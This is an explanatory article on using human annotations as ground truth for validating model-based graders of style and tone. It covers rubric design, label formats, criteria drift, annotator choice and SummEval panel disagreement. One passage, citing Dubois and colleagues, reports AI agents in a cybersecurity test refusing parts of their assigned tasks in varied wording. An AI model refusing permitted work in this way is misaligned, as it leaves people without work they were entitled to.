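# Human annotations as the reference for grading model outputs, and how well model-based graders match human judgement

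## What human labels and model graders are for

Anyone who builds a product on a language model needs to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. Some outputs can be checked directly, such as a sum or a program that has tests. Style and tone can't be checked this way, so developers usually rely on human judgement. People read a sample of outputs and record what they think of each. Developers then use those records as the standard for everything else, including other language models that judge outputs on a larger scale.

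This arrangement can fail if the human labels have no definite meaning or, independently, if the model graders' judgements don't match those labels.

### The basic terms

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant. A customer writes that a replacement kettle arrived broken, like the first one, and the assistant replies that refunds require a photograph, as the shop's policy states. The reply is accurate, but people have to decide whether its tone is acceptable.

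An annotation is one person's recorded judgement of one output. It can be a rating ("fail"), a category ("cold") or a critique, which is a short written reason ("no apology, and this is the second broken kettle"). The person who gives it is an annotator, or rater. A rubric is the written criteria by which a person or a model judges an output. The shop's rubric might contain the line "acknowledge the customer's trouble before mentioning any rule". A reference label, which papers also call a gold label or ground truth, is the human label that developers treat as correct when they check an automatic judge. If the shop's reference label for the kettle reply is "fail", a model that passes the reply has made an error.

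A grader is a language model prompted or trained to judge outputs. For example, it might receive the kettle reply and the rubric and return "fail". Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, give the names "LLM-as-a-Judge" (LLM stands for large language model) and "autograders", while other writers prefer "autorater". A check that runs as ordinary code, such as a word count, is a code grader.

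Pointwise grading judges one output by itself, such as whether the kettle reply passes. Pairwise grading compares two replies to the same customer, for example to decide which has the better tone. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of each. Comparing every pair among *n* versions of the assistant takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons per customer message, which is 15 for six versions and 190 for twenty. Pointwise grading needs only *n* judgements, but it may miss a slight difference between two close replies, and its scores may shift when the model behind the grader changes. A shop that wants to know how often its assistant is rude has only one reply per customer to grade, so pointwise grading is the natural choice.

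### Four uses for one annotation

OpenAI's guide *Getting started with datasets* lists four uses for good annotations. They serve as ground truth for the behaviour the developer wants, "including subjective elements, like style and tone". They also provide material for automatic prompt improvement, help developers diagnose where a prompt falls short, particularly in subtle or infrequent cases, and help ensure that graders match the developer's intent.

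The second use is in a prompt optimiser, a program that uses scores, labels or critiques to rewrite a prompt and then tests the new versions. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* accepted Good/Bad ratings, custom categories, critiques and grader results. OpenAI advised users to give both a rating and a detailed critique.

OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) illustrates diagnosis with an assistant that answers questions from prospective tenants. A person reads failing conversations and notes what went wrong in each, such as an offer of an unavailable tour time or a list of amenities in one block of text. The person then groups the notes into broader categories and counts them. If 35% of failures concern tour scheduling and only 10% concern formatting, for example, the developer knows which part of the prompt to work on first. The document also recommends that developers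 measure a grader against a human expert's labels before trusting its verdicts.

These uses require different things from the annotator. A bare "fail" on the kettle reply is enough to check a grader, since the only question is whether the grader also returns "fail". The same label is nearly useless to someone rewriting the prompt, because it doesn't show what the assistant should have written. The uses can also conflict. Once a developer has tuned a grader on a set of labels, a good score on those labels is weak evidence that the grader works, so checking it requires labels that weren't used in the tuning.

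Ground truth comes first in OpenAI's list, and the other items depend on it. If the "fail" label on the kettle reply was arbitrary, the optimiser will still adjust the prompt to fit it, and the grader will score higher for reproducing it.

### In what sense a tone label is ground truth

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the phrase "ground truth" to remote sensing, where researchers have used it since the 1960s for information gathered by direct measurement on the ground rather than by interpreting an image taken from far away. For example, an analyst who thinks a patch of a satellite picture is wheat can send somebody to the field to check.

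A label for tone records what the chosen annotators want from a reply, given their instructions. If they want an apology first, a reply without one fails, and no outside fact can prove them wrong. Labels for arithmetic and code can be checked independently. If three annotators all wrote that 17 × 6 is 112, arithmetic would show that all three were wrong. A unit test, a small program that checks whether another program behaves as intended, can likewise show that code fails when a reviewer was sure it worked.

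Tone labels can still be wrong by the annotators' own standard. An annotator can click the wrong button, misread the rubric, or reconsider the label the next day. Bringing in different annotators may also change the labels, but in that case the shop has adopted a new standard rather than corrected the old one.

The shop does have outside facts to go on, such as whether customers come back, but these are about what a reply leads to, not its tone. A customer may well return after a cold reply that brought a quick refund. If the shop cares most about return visits, it can measure those directly instead of tone.

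The way a developer sets up annotation determines whose preferences the labels record. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish a prescriptive approach, in which annotators apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines, from a descriptive one, in which they report their own views. The researchers urge dataset creators to choose one and record which they chose. Under prescriptive guidelines, an annotator can be wrong, because labels can be checked against a written rule. A developer with a house style presumably wants prescriptive labels, but if its rubric is vague, it will get descriptive ones.

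Högberg and colleagues would dispute the contrast between tone and measurement, because they hold that people construct every ground truth, including those that come from instruments. In one of their cases, a model sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. The investigators then assigned the same pixels to five coarser classes, trained a new model and got 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for. In another case, researchers counted a Martian crater as fresh only if they had one image from before the impact and one from after, so they probably labelled some fresh craters "not fresh".

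The argument is sound, but the crater case also shows its limit. Calling some of those craters "genuinely fresh" assumes that the label is wrong about a fact that an earlier photograph could reveal. No comparable evidence could turn up for the kettle reply.

Their practical warning still applies to tone. In a well-known mushroom dataset, the compilers put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and the dataset no longer shows which species those were. A team that tells its annotators to fail every doubtful reply would lose information in the same way, because nobody could later separate the rude replies from the borderline ones.

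Annotators also share a standard more on some tasks than on others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates tasks such as reading handwritten digits, where it may be reasonable to assume one true value that all annotators approximate, from tasks such as judging sentiment or toxicity, where disagreement may reflect several coherent readings. It leaves researchers to find out which description fits a given set of labels. Tone looks closer to sentiment than to digits, but a particular shop would need to check that in its own data.

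### Kinds of grader, and which of them need labels

OpenAI's dataset guide describes five kinds of automatic check and calls them all "graders." Two of the five use a language model as the judge.

| Type | How it produces a result | Example | Need for human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Compares the output with a reference, string against string | The output is the word "Hardware" | Needs a reference answer for every item, often from a person |
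| Text similarity | Compares embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of the output and a reference | Closeness to a reply that a skilled agent wrote | Needs a reference text for every item |
| Numeric score by a model | A language model assigns a number | Friendliness from 1 to 5 | Runs without them; needs them to show that its scores match people's |
| Category by a model | A language model picks from a fixed list | Tone: pass or fail | Runs without them; needs them to show that its choices match people's |
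| Code | A short program computes the result | Fewer than 50 words | None, once someone has chosen the limit |

Whether an evaluation needs human labels depends on where its reference answers come from, and has little to do with how sophisticated the check is. OpenAI's guide to building evaluations through code gives the example of a model that sorts IT support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" or "Other". The grader only tests whether the model's output is identical to the reference label, but a person had to supply that label and decide, for instance, that a question about restaurants in Cleveland counts as "Other". In the dataset guide's example, the reference columns hold companies' actual revenue and income, which come from accounts and need no annotator.

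Keyword searches can misjudge tone, even though code is inexpensive to run and gives the same result every time. Dubois and colleagues found a similar problem when they suspected that AI agents in a cybersecurity test were refusing parts of their tasks. They searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which turned up a few cases. When they reviewed the results by hand, they found that models refused in varied language and that some clear refusals contained none of the obvious words. A shop that checked tone by searching its replies for "sorry" could miss suitable replies in the same way, and it would also pass unsuitable ones such as "Sorry, that is our policy".

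A model grader handles varied wording better than an exact-match check, but the risk is that it returns verdicts even if nobody has compared them with a person's. An exact-match check can't run without reference answers, whereas a tone grader returns passes and fails even when there are no human labels to check them against.

### How model grading became common

Developers were trying out language models as judges before mid-2023, but Zheng and colleagues did much to make the practice respectable. The older automatic measures score an output by its similarity to a reference answer, which helps little when a question has many good answers. Zheng and colleagues took human evaluation as the gold standard, called it "exceptionally slow and costly", and tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could replace it.

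MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Agreement here means the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

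That comparison leaves out ties, which were about a third of the results. Some were cases where a judge saw no difference between the answers. Others arose because GPT-4's choice sometimes flipped when the two answers swapped places, so the researchers asked it twice and counted an inconsistent result as a tie. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, where random choice would give 33%. The grader still does about as well as another person would, but neither does very well on this measure. Unlike chance-corrected coefficients, these raw percentages also make no allowance for luck. Agreement ranged from 70% when the two models were of similar quality to nearly 100% when one was far better.

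When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of such cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have caught things they had overlooked, or its fluent explanations may have persuaded them. The figures are consistent with either explanation, and in both cases many of the human labels that differed from GPT-4's were less settled than a single recorded vote suggests.

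Later researchers still use models to grade outputs and human judgements to check those graders. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) traces model grading back to MT-Bench and to G-Eval, a method from the same year that gave GPT-4 explicit criteria and a form to fill in. The paper still treats human preference as an important reference for validating graders, and notes that the early results with strong models do not establish that smaller local models judge as reliably.

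### The closing of OpenAI's platform

OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (6 October 2025) announced two additions to Evals, the company's evaluation platform: datasets that combined human annotations with automatic graders, and an optimiser that generated new prompts from both. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the platform. According to its *Deprecations* page, existing evaluations would become read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and API, including the graders, would shut down on 30 November.

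The closure very probably went ahead. On 1 December, Gonzales (2026) repeated the schedule in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* and mentioned no postponement, but did not confirm that access had ended. Gonzales worried about teams that hadn't moved, because a test that never ran can be harder to notice than one that failed, especially if the release process still shows a pass.

The procedure doesn't depend on the product. In its guide to moving to Promptfoo, an open-source evaluation tool, OpenAI (2026) notes that the two systems both use test data, prompts, models and scoring criteria. Human labels are the easiest part to move, since a column of passes and fails fits in any spreadsheet. Graders take more work. OpenAI warns that similarity scores may differ in another system, and that anyone who recreates a grader should validate it again before relying on it. Validating it again also requires human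 labels.

### Two hundred replies

To set up its evaluation, the shop with the kettle customer takes 200 replies from its support assistant, each with the customer message that prompted it. Three people, working separately, mark every reply pass or fail for tone and write a one-sentence critique of each reply they fail. This produces 600 pointwise ratings.

The annotators judge only tone, so a courteous reply can pass even if it gives the wrong refund deadline, and the kettle reply can fail even though it is accurate. The shop has other ways to check deadlines, but it relies on these three people to judge tone. The word "tone" is the only instruction it has for them before they start.

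## Turning style and tone into something people can label

If the three annotators started now, each would have to decide alone what "tone" covers. One might fail curt replies while another failed gushing ones, so it would be unclear what the 600 ratings measured.

A written definition helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. In *CALICO*, Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied two trained coders who used the same codebook to label messages that people had sent to AI companions. The coders agreed on the level of self-disclosure in 67.4% of messages, but on its intimacy in only 34.8%. The researchers then tuned a model's prompt on the first coder's intimacy labels and tested it on other messages, where it matched the first coder 75.2% of the time and the second 41.0%. A prompt tuned on the second coder's labels matched the second coder 71.4% of the time and the first 51.4%. With only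 35 test messages, these figures are rough, but they suggest that each coder had a fairly steady idea of intimacy and that the codebook didn't settle whose idea to use. The shop therefore needs to try its definitions on real replies before the main labelling.

### Reading first, defining later

OpenAI's example of an assistant for prospective tenants illustrates the usual procedure, which comes from qualitative research. Researchers in that field call writing the free-form notes open coding and grouping them into categories axial coding. OpenAI suggests starting with about 50 failing outputs. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, recommends reading at least 30 outputs by hand from a varied pool of about 100, and continuing until new outputs stop revealing new kinds of failure. OpenAI credits its process to Shankar and Husain's course material, so the two recommendations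 aren't independent. Husain and Shankar describe their advice as "sharp opinions about what works in most cases".

The main reason to delay the rubric is that reviewers with a checklist tend to overlook anything that isn't on it. For a similar reason, hamel.dev advises against letting a model suggest faults until a person has annotated those first 30 outputs. The guide also tells readers to write down faults the model didn't cause, such as a missing tracking link, and to work out the causes later.

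*LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation guidelines for model graders, calls for developers to start instead by defining the concept clearly. They then state explicit criteria for it, drawing on earlier expert work, and explain how they validated any new criteria. The shop can combine the two approaches by deciding in advance to judge tone and not accuracy, then reading its own replies to find which faults of tone occur.

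OpenAI's starting point of 50 *failing* outputs is awkward here, because nobody has yet decided which replies fail. Lenny's Newsletter recommends random sampling at the start, and only later a search among conversations with complaints or unusual lengths. So the shop's support manager draws 50 replies at random from outside the 200, which keeps those 200 fresh for the main labelling. The manager writes 23 notes on 19 of the replies, including these:

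- "tells the customer they should have read the size chart"
- "'Great news!' and then no refund"
- "four paragraphs before the answer"
- "tracking link is dead"

Eight notes are about replies that blame the customer, six are about misplaced cheerfulness, and five are about padding. The other four are about dead links and a wrong refund deadline, so they go to the people who can fix those. Grouping the notes takes some judgement. The "Great news!" note, for example, could have started a category for misleading replies. A useful test is whether a reply can have one fault without the other. A cheerful reply can be honest, so the manager keeps cheerfulness separate from dishonesty.

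### Three criteria in place of "bad tone"

Each category then needs a definition and three examples.

| Criterion | A reply fails if | Failing example | Passing example | Borderline example and ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blaming the customer | It states or implies that the customer caused the problem | "You should have checked the size chart before ordering." | "Here is the size chart, in case it helps with the exchange." | "The courier left the parcel with the neighbour you named." Pass: the customer needs this fact |
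| False cheerfulness | It is brighter than the customer's situation warrants | "Great news! We can't refund this, but you get to keep it!" | "Good news: your replacement left our warehouse today." | "Thanks so much for reaching out!" at the top of a reply to a complaint. Pass only if the next sentence addresses the complaint |
| Needless length | The customer could lose part of it without missing anything useful | Three paragraphs about the returns policy before a "yes" | A long reply with six steps that the customer has to follow | One sentence that repeats the customer's question. Pass |

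The borderline column is probably the most useful, because people would agree on the clear cases without any definition. The last row also shows why needless length requires human judgement, because a code grader with a word limit would fail the six necessary steps along with the padding.

In the pilot that follows, two people label 20 more replies separately, then discuss every difference. They also apply the definitions to the kettle reply and disagree. One passes it on blame because nothing in it accuses the customer. The other fails it because demanding a photograph after a second broken kettle, without expressing any regret, sounds as if the shop doubts the customer's story. The manager agrees with the fail and widens the definition so that a reply also fails if it implies that the customer may be lying. A request for proof counts as implying this unless the reply first acknowledges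 the customer's trouble.

Splitting a quality into parts also shows which part is hard to judge. A single score would hide this. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) divides emotional support from language models into three constructs: Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Its expert annotators agreed least on Endorse, with a weighted kappa of 0.40, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The uncertainty interval ran from 0.04 to 0.64, so their agreement may have been barely better than chance.

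The shop still wants one verdict per reply, so it fails a reply for tone if the reply fails any of the three criteria. Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, suggests the same rule for combining separate model graders. Each annotator will still give each of the 200 replies a single pass or fail, but the shop will now know which criteria caused each fail.

### What form the label should take

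Besides a pass or fail judgement, the shop could ask for a number, a category, a choice between two replies or a critique.

The case for pass or fail comes mostly from practitioners. *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (hamel.dev, 2025) argues that annotators disagree about adjacent points such as 3 and 4, that they choose the middle of the scale to avoid hard decisions, and that a scale needs larger samples to detect a difference. Yan adds that managers sometimes ask for fine-grained scores so that they can move the pass mark later. In Yan's experience, none ever does, and they end up asking someone to recommend a threshold.

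The claim about sample size is doubtful as a general rule. Reducing a good scale to two labels normally loses information, so a developer needs more outputs, not fewer, to detect the same change. The claim holds only if the extra points on the scale are mostly noise, which is the same objection as the one about 3 and 4.

Pass-or-fail labels don't record how serious a fault is. If a new prompt turns insulting replies into slightly tactless ones, the failure rate may not change. hamel.dev suggests tracking gradual progress with several narrower checks instead. The three tone criteria can be used this way, since a reply that used to fail all three may now fail only one. An annotator who is torn between pass and fail also has to pick one, unless the scheme lets people mark every rating they would accept.

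A category, such as "blames the customer", names the fault, so the shop can count how often each one occurs. Categories work badly when the annotator may pick only one, because a reply can both blame the customer and be too long. Three separate pass-or-fail questions avoid this problem but take more work per reply.

Choosing between two replies is easier for annotators than scoring one, because they don't need an absolute standard. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers in which relative judgements produced more consistent orderings than absolute scores did. Yan recommends pass or fail labels for objective criteria, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, and win, lose or tie comparisons for subjective ones, such as which summary is more concise. Annotators should be allowed to call a tie, because forcing a choice between near-identical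 outputs adds noise.

By that advice, the shop should compare pairs of replies, because tone is very subjective. But comparisons can't show how many replies are rude, because the better reply in a pair may also be rude. The narrower criteria also weaken the case for pairs. "Does this reply imply that the customer is at fault?" is more definite than "Is the tone good?", and people can answer it about one reply at a time. Pairs would suit the shop better if it were choosing between two versions of the assistant's prompt.

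A critique gives a reason and can record a fault that nobody thought to ask about. But critiques are slow to write, and someone has to sort them into categories before they can be counted. They work best alongside another label, and prompt optimisers can use them too. Lenny's Newsletter describes an expert who gives a verdict and a critique for every output, including the passes. The shop plans to collect critiques only for fails. This saves time but leaves no record of why a doubtful reply passed, so it would help to ask for a few words on narrow passes too.

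### If the label is a number

Teams that still want a scale have to choose its range. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six language models each scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales. The students waited about a week or more between scales so that they would be less likely to remember their earlier scores.

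The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Ordinary correlation asks only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, whereas this version of the ICC also penalises a constant gap between them. For two raters and *n* items it is

ICC = (*I* − *E*) / (*I* + *E* + (2/*n*)(*R* − *E*)),

where *I* reflects how widely the items' average scores spread, *R* how far apart the two raters' averages lie, and *E* the variation left over. (All three are mean squares from an analysis of variance.) Suppose people give four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1. Here *I* is 3.33, *R* is 2 and *E* is 0, so the ICC is only 0.77.

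In the figures below, one "rater" is the average of the twelve people and the other is the average of the six models.

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks together | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice (moral dilemmas) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
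| SummEval (quality of summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truth of answers) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (quality of open-ended answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0-to-5 scale gave the closest match overall and on four of the six benchmarks, but its overall lead over the 0-to-100 scale was only 0.013. When the researchers reran two of the models at four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, the 0-to-5 scale came first or tied for first in six of the eight comparisons. Agreement depended far more on the kind of task than on the scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, it fell from 0.905 for sentence similarity to 0.517 for open-ended answers, and tone is probably closer to the latter.

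Li and colleagues let raters use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so their result doesn't support the usual five-point rating in whole numbers. They tested the range of the scale rather than the number of options, and they included no pass-or-fail condition. They also averaged twelve people's scores, which reduces the effect of a problem practitioners complain about, that one person gives a 3 where another gives a 4. The study and the practitioners can therefore both be right. A team with three annotators who score in whole numbers is closer to the situation the practitioners describe.

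Later work with newer models makes it less clear which range to choose. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four scales, then converted all the scores to the 1-to-7 scale that their human annotators had used. The finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, came slightly closer to the human ratings than 1 to 7 and −3 to 3 did, with an average error per item of 0.44 points against 0.55. But some of this apparent advantage may come from the −3 to 3 scale being especially bad. On that scale, models overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" when it was only the midpoint.

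Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) tested five models in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* and found the same weakness. They built 16 scales and changed one feature at a time, either the range, the use of fractions or the use of negative numbers. They then divided each scale into a low, middle and high third. A single change moved roughly 20% of texts into a different third. The share was between 29% and 40% for toxicity, depending on the feature, and at most 10% for sentiment. Giving the models a detailed rubric made almost no difference.

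Jo and colleagues suspect that toxicity suffers most because it runs in one direction, from none to a great deal, so a negative score has no clear meaning. It was the only such quality they tested, so they can't rule out other explanations. Blame, false cheerfulness and needless length also run in one direction. A team scoring them should start the scale at 0, for "none of this fault", and keep the same scale throughout, because scores from different scales may not be comparable even after conversion.

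### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that definitions often change after the pilot, whereas everything so far assumes they stay fixed. In the study, nine practitioners who had built products on language models thought aloud while using EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria, writes automatic checks for them and keeps the checks that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The outputs they judged came from a model that had picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Each participant had up to 40 minutes.

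Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also showed them what their criteria were. The researchers called this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output in which some extracted entity wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns. One of the two also admitted failing outputs that seemed acceptable in order to stay consistent with earlier grades. Reading outputs before choosing criteria helped, but the people who did so still revised their criteria afterwards.

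The second form of drift occurred in the shop's pilot, when the kettle reply changed what "blaming the customer" meant. That revision made the standard stricter, whereas the proper-noun revision loosened it towards what the model was already doing. An outsider can't easily tell whether those two participants had discovered what they wanted or had merely got used to the model's mistakes. The shop runs the same risk, because an annotator who has read a hundred chirpy replies may stop noticing the chirpiness. If the shop keeps the original wording on file and has the manager approve each change, any loosening will at least be deliberate.

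The study was small and qualitative, so it can't show how often drift occurs or how many labels it affects. Shankar and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on which outputs people saw, but the 40-minute sessions couldn't test this. Chopra and colleagues later found support for the argument when they watched 12 practitioners refine model-generated scores for tasks such as marking essays and screening job applicants. These practitioners also discovered their criteria gradually as they read, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. Three of the original researchers, including Shankar, also worked on this study, so it isn't fully independent.

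Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how steady people's ratings are over time. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same idea in both. The ICC between a person's two ratings of that idea was 0.59. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance, and the weight people gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed much the same. They had also tuned a system to choose ideas according to the first round of ratings. Its choices seemed to do better in the second round, but the gain disappeared once they adjusted for each person's change on the repeated idea.

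Despite the title, this looks more like unsteadiness than criteria drift, because people's priorities held while their individual scores varied around them. The two problems need different remedies. If an annotator's scores vary around a fixed standard, averaging several labels for the same item will help. If the standard itself has changed, the old and new labels measure different things, and averaging them mixes two standards. Repeating items is an easy way to check for either problem. The shop could put the same ten replies near the beginning and the end of each annotator's list and compare the verdicts. Ten replies are too few to measure a rate of change, but if several verdicts flip in the same direction, the standard has probably moved.

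Labels from the first days of a project are therefore provisional. The shop should store the version of the definition with each label and, when a definition changes, recheck the labels that the change could affect, which is usually only some of them. Widening "blaming the customer" can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass, so annotators only need to recheck replies that passed on that criterion. If the shop narrows the definition, they need to recheck the fails instead. Without these checks, a grader that applies the current definition correctly will appear to make mistakes wherever the reference labels still follow the old one.

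## Choosing who does the labelling

The shop has defined its three faults of tone, but it hasn't decided who should apply the definitions to the 200 replies. It could ask its support manager alone or a few experienced support agents to label them, pay strangers through a crowdsourcing site, or rely on customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

| Source of labels | Suited to | Cost | How it tends to fail |
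|---|---|---|---|
| One responsible expert | A house style that one person has the authority to decide | Several hours of a busy person's time, with little coordination | One person's quirks become the standard, and no second set of labels exposes them |
| Panel of experts | Faults that take training to notice | The same hours for every member | Members disagree, or agree only because they saw each other's labels |
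| Crowdworkers | Large volumes, and the reactions of ordinary readers | Low hourly pay, plus the work of screening people and checking their answers | They miss subtle faults, rate something else, or paste in a model's answers |
| The product's users | Finding problems in real use | Almost nothing | They rate the outcome, or how it compared with their expectations |

### One expert or several

A single expert gives the shop one clear standard, but the labels will look consistent even if that standard is odd. Only comparing their labels revealed how far the two *CALICO* coders differed. A quick safeguard is to have a second person label part of the sample. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a 2026 paper on how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses and a second labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels. If labelling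 each of the shop's replies takes a minute, the manager needs over three hours for all 200, and a colleague could label 60 of them in an hour.

A full panel shows more of the disagreement but doesn't settle it. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts, including a professor who had led hundreds of workshops on the subject, each made 1,050 annotations. The experts mostly agreed. The researchers considered the remaining disagreements reasonable, so they didn't treat the expert labels as ground truth. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) likewise studies disagreement among experts rather than treating it as noise to remove. But the shop has to ship one assistant, so someone still needs the authority to rule on disputed cases.

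Whether experts are worth the expense depends on whether other people can see the fault. *What Users Cannot See* compared two clinically trained raters with 94 lay people recruited through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site. One of the faults was endorsement, which includes agreeing with a distressed person's account of who is to blame. By majority view of about three raters per reply, the lay people caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked (60%, with an uncertainty interval from 42% to 75%). They did better on comforting behaviour, catching 86%. A reply that quietly implies the customer is lying may be as easy to miss as endorsement, but most people can probably spot false cheerfulness.

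Crowdworkers may also disagree so much that the problem is obvious. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 assistant responses, and chance-corrected agreement between each person and the average of the others was only 0.32. A panel that agrees well can be more misleading, because developers see no sign that its labels need checking.

### Two panels and the same 1,600 summaries

SummEval, a public dataset from 2021, contains summaries that 16 systems wrote of the same 100 news articles. Three experts in summarisation and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The dataset's creators found almost no correlation between the two panels' ratings and used the experts'. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examines how the choice of panel affects a grader's apparent quality. A version of the open model Qwen2.5 scored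 each summary once per criterion, and Narayanan compared those scores with each panel's average.

| Correlation between | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader and expert average | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
| Grader and crowd average | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Expert average and crowd average | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
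| One expert and the other two | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.794 | 0.595 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |

This grader would seem fairly good to a team with only the expert ratings and useless to one with only the crowd ratings.

Random clicking by the crowdworkers doesn't explain the gap, because they agreed with each other, at about 0.62 on every criterion. A weak grader doesn't explain it either. Narayanan tried six sizes of the model, the largest 64 times the smallest. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053. The experts' average rating predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the grader did.

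Agreement within a panel shows that its members respond to the same thing, but not what that thing is. Suppose five people label the shop's replies for tone, but all of them react to how bad the customer's problem is. They fail the replies about broken kettles and pass the replies about gift receipts. They agree almost perfectly, even if the assistant was kind about the kettles and curt about the receipts. Correcting for noise among the annotators wouldn't help, because they hardly disagree.

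Narayanan therefore checked whether the ratings varied with the thing SummEval is meant to compare, which is the 16 systems. The measure is the share of all variation in the ratings that lies between systems:

η² = Σ *n*ₛ(*m*ₛ − *m*)² / Σ (*x*ᵢ − *m*)²

Here *x*ᵢ is a panel's average rating of one summary, *m* is the average over all the summaries, and *m*ₛ is the average over the *n*ₛ summaries that system *s* wrote. The value is 0 if every system has the same average, and 1 if the systems differ but each system's summaries all receive the same rating. Narayanan shuffled which system went with which rating and found that chance alone produces about 0.009 in this dataset.

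The experts' values ranged from 0.18 to 0.34 and the grader's from 0.32 to 0.45. The crowd's ranged from only 0.006 to 0.012, so the crowd ratings contained no detectable information about which system wrote better summaries. When Narayanan grouped the ratings by news article instead, the crowd's values were 0.11 to 0.16, against 0.06 expected by chance. The crowdworkers were responding partly to something that all 16 summaries of an article shared, much as the imagined annotators respond to the customer's problem.

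The shop could run this check if two versions of its assistant answered the same messages, but a low value would be ambiguous because two equally polite versions should get equal ratings. The low value is informative in SummEval because the experts and the grader both found differences between the systems. A high value doesn't prove that the panel is good either, since raters could be telling systems apart by length or another irrelevant feature. When Narayanan removed the effect of length, the grader's average value fell only from 0.395 to 0.369.

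Nobody knows why the panels diverge. The article accounts for only a small part of what the crowdworkers agreed about, so the cause could be a data error that Narayanan's checks don't rule out. If somebody had attached each article's crowd ratings to the wrong summaries of that article, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other, and ratings would still differ between articles but not between systems. Narayanan confirmed that the data reproduce the published agreement figures, but this error would not change those figures. There is no direct evidence that it happened.

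The panels also followed different procedures. The crowd rated once, while the experts rated twice and could see each other's first scores during the second round. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives chance-corrected agreement among the experts as 0.41 after the first round, below the crowd's 0.49, and 0.71 after the second. Much of the experts' consistency therefore came from the procedure rather than their expertise.

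Narayanan tested one dataset, one family of models and one prompt. Haldar and colleagues provide a partial check with two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. Both had moderate chance-corrected agreement with the experts on three criteria (0.48 to 0.64), but agreement on fluency was negative. The researchers suspect their own rubric caused this, because it penalised formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case.

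This evidence means that a claim such as "the grader correlates 0.55 with humans" is incomplete until the developer says which humans. It doesn't prove the experts right or show that crowdworkers are careless. SummEval's crowdworkers were native English speakers who had passed a screening and earned about $12 an hour.

### Professional translators and crowdworkers

Machine translation researchers had a similar problem five years earlier. WMT, an annual competition, ranks translation systems by human ratings. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark every error and its severity in entries from 2020, with human translations mixed in. For Chinese to English, the professionals placed the two human translations first and second. WMT's crowdworkers had rated only one of the two and placed it last of nine.

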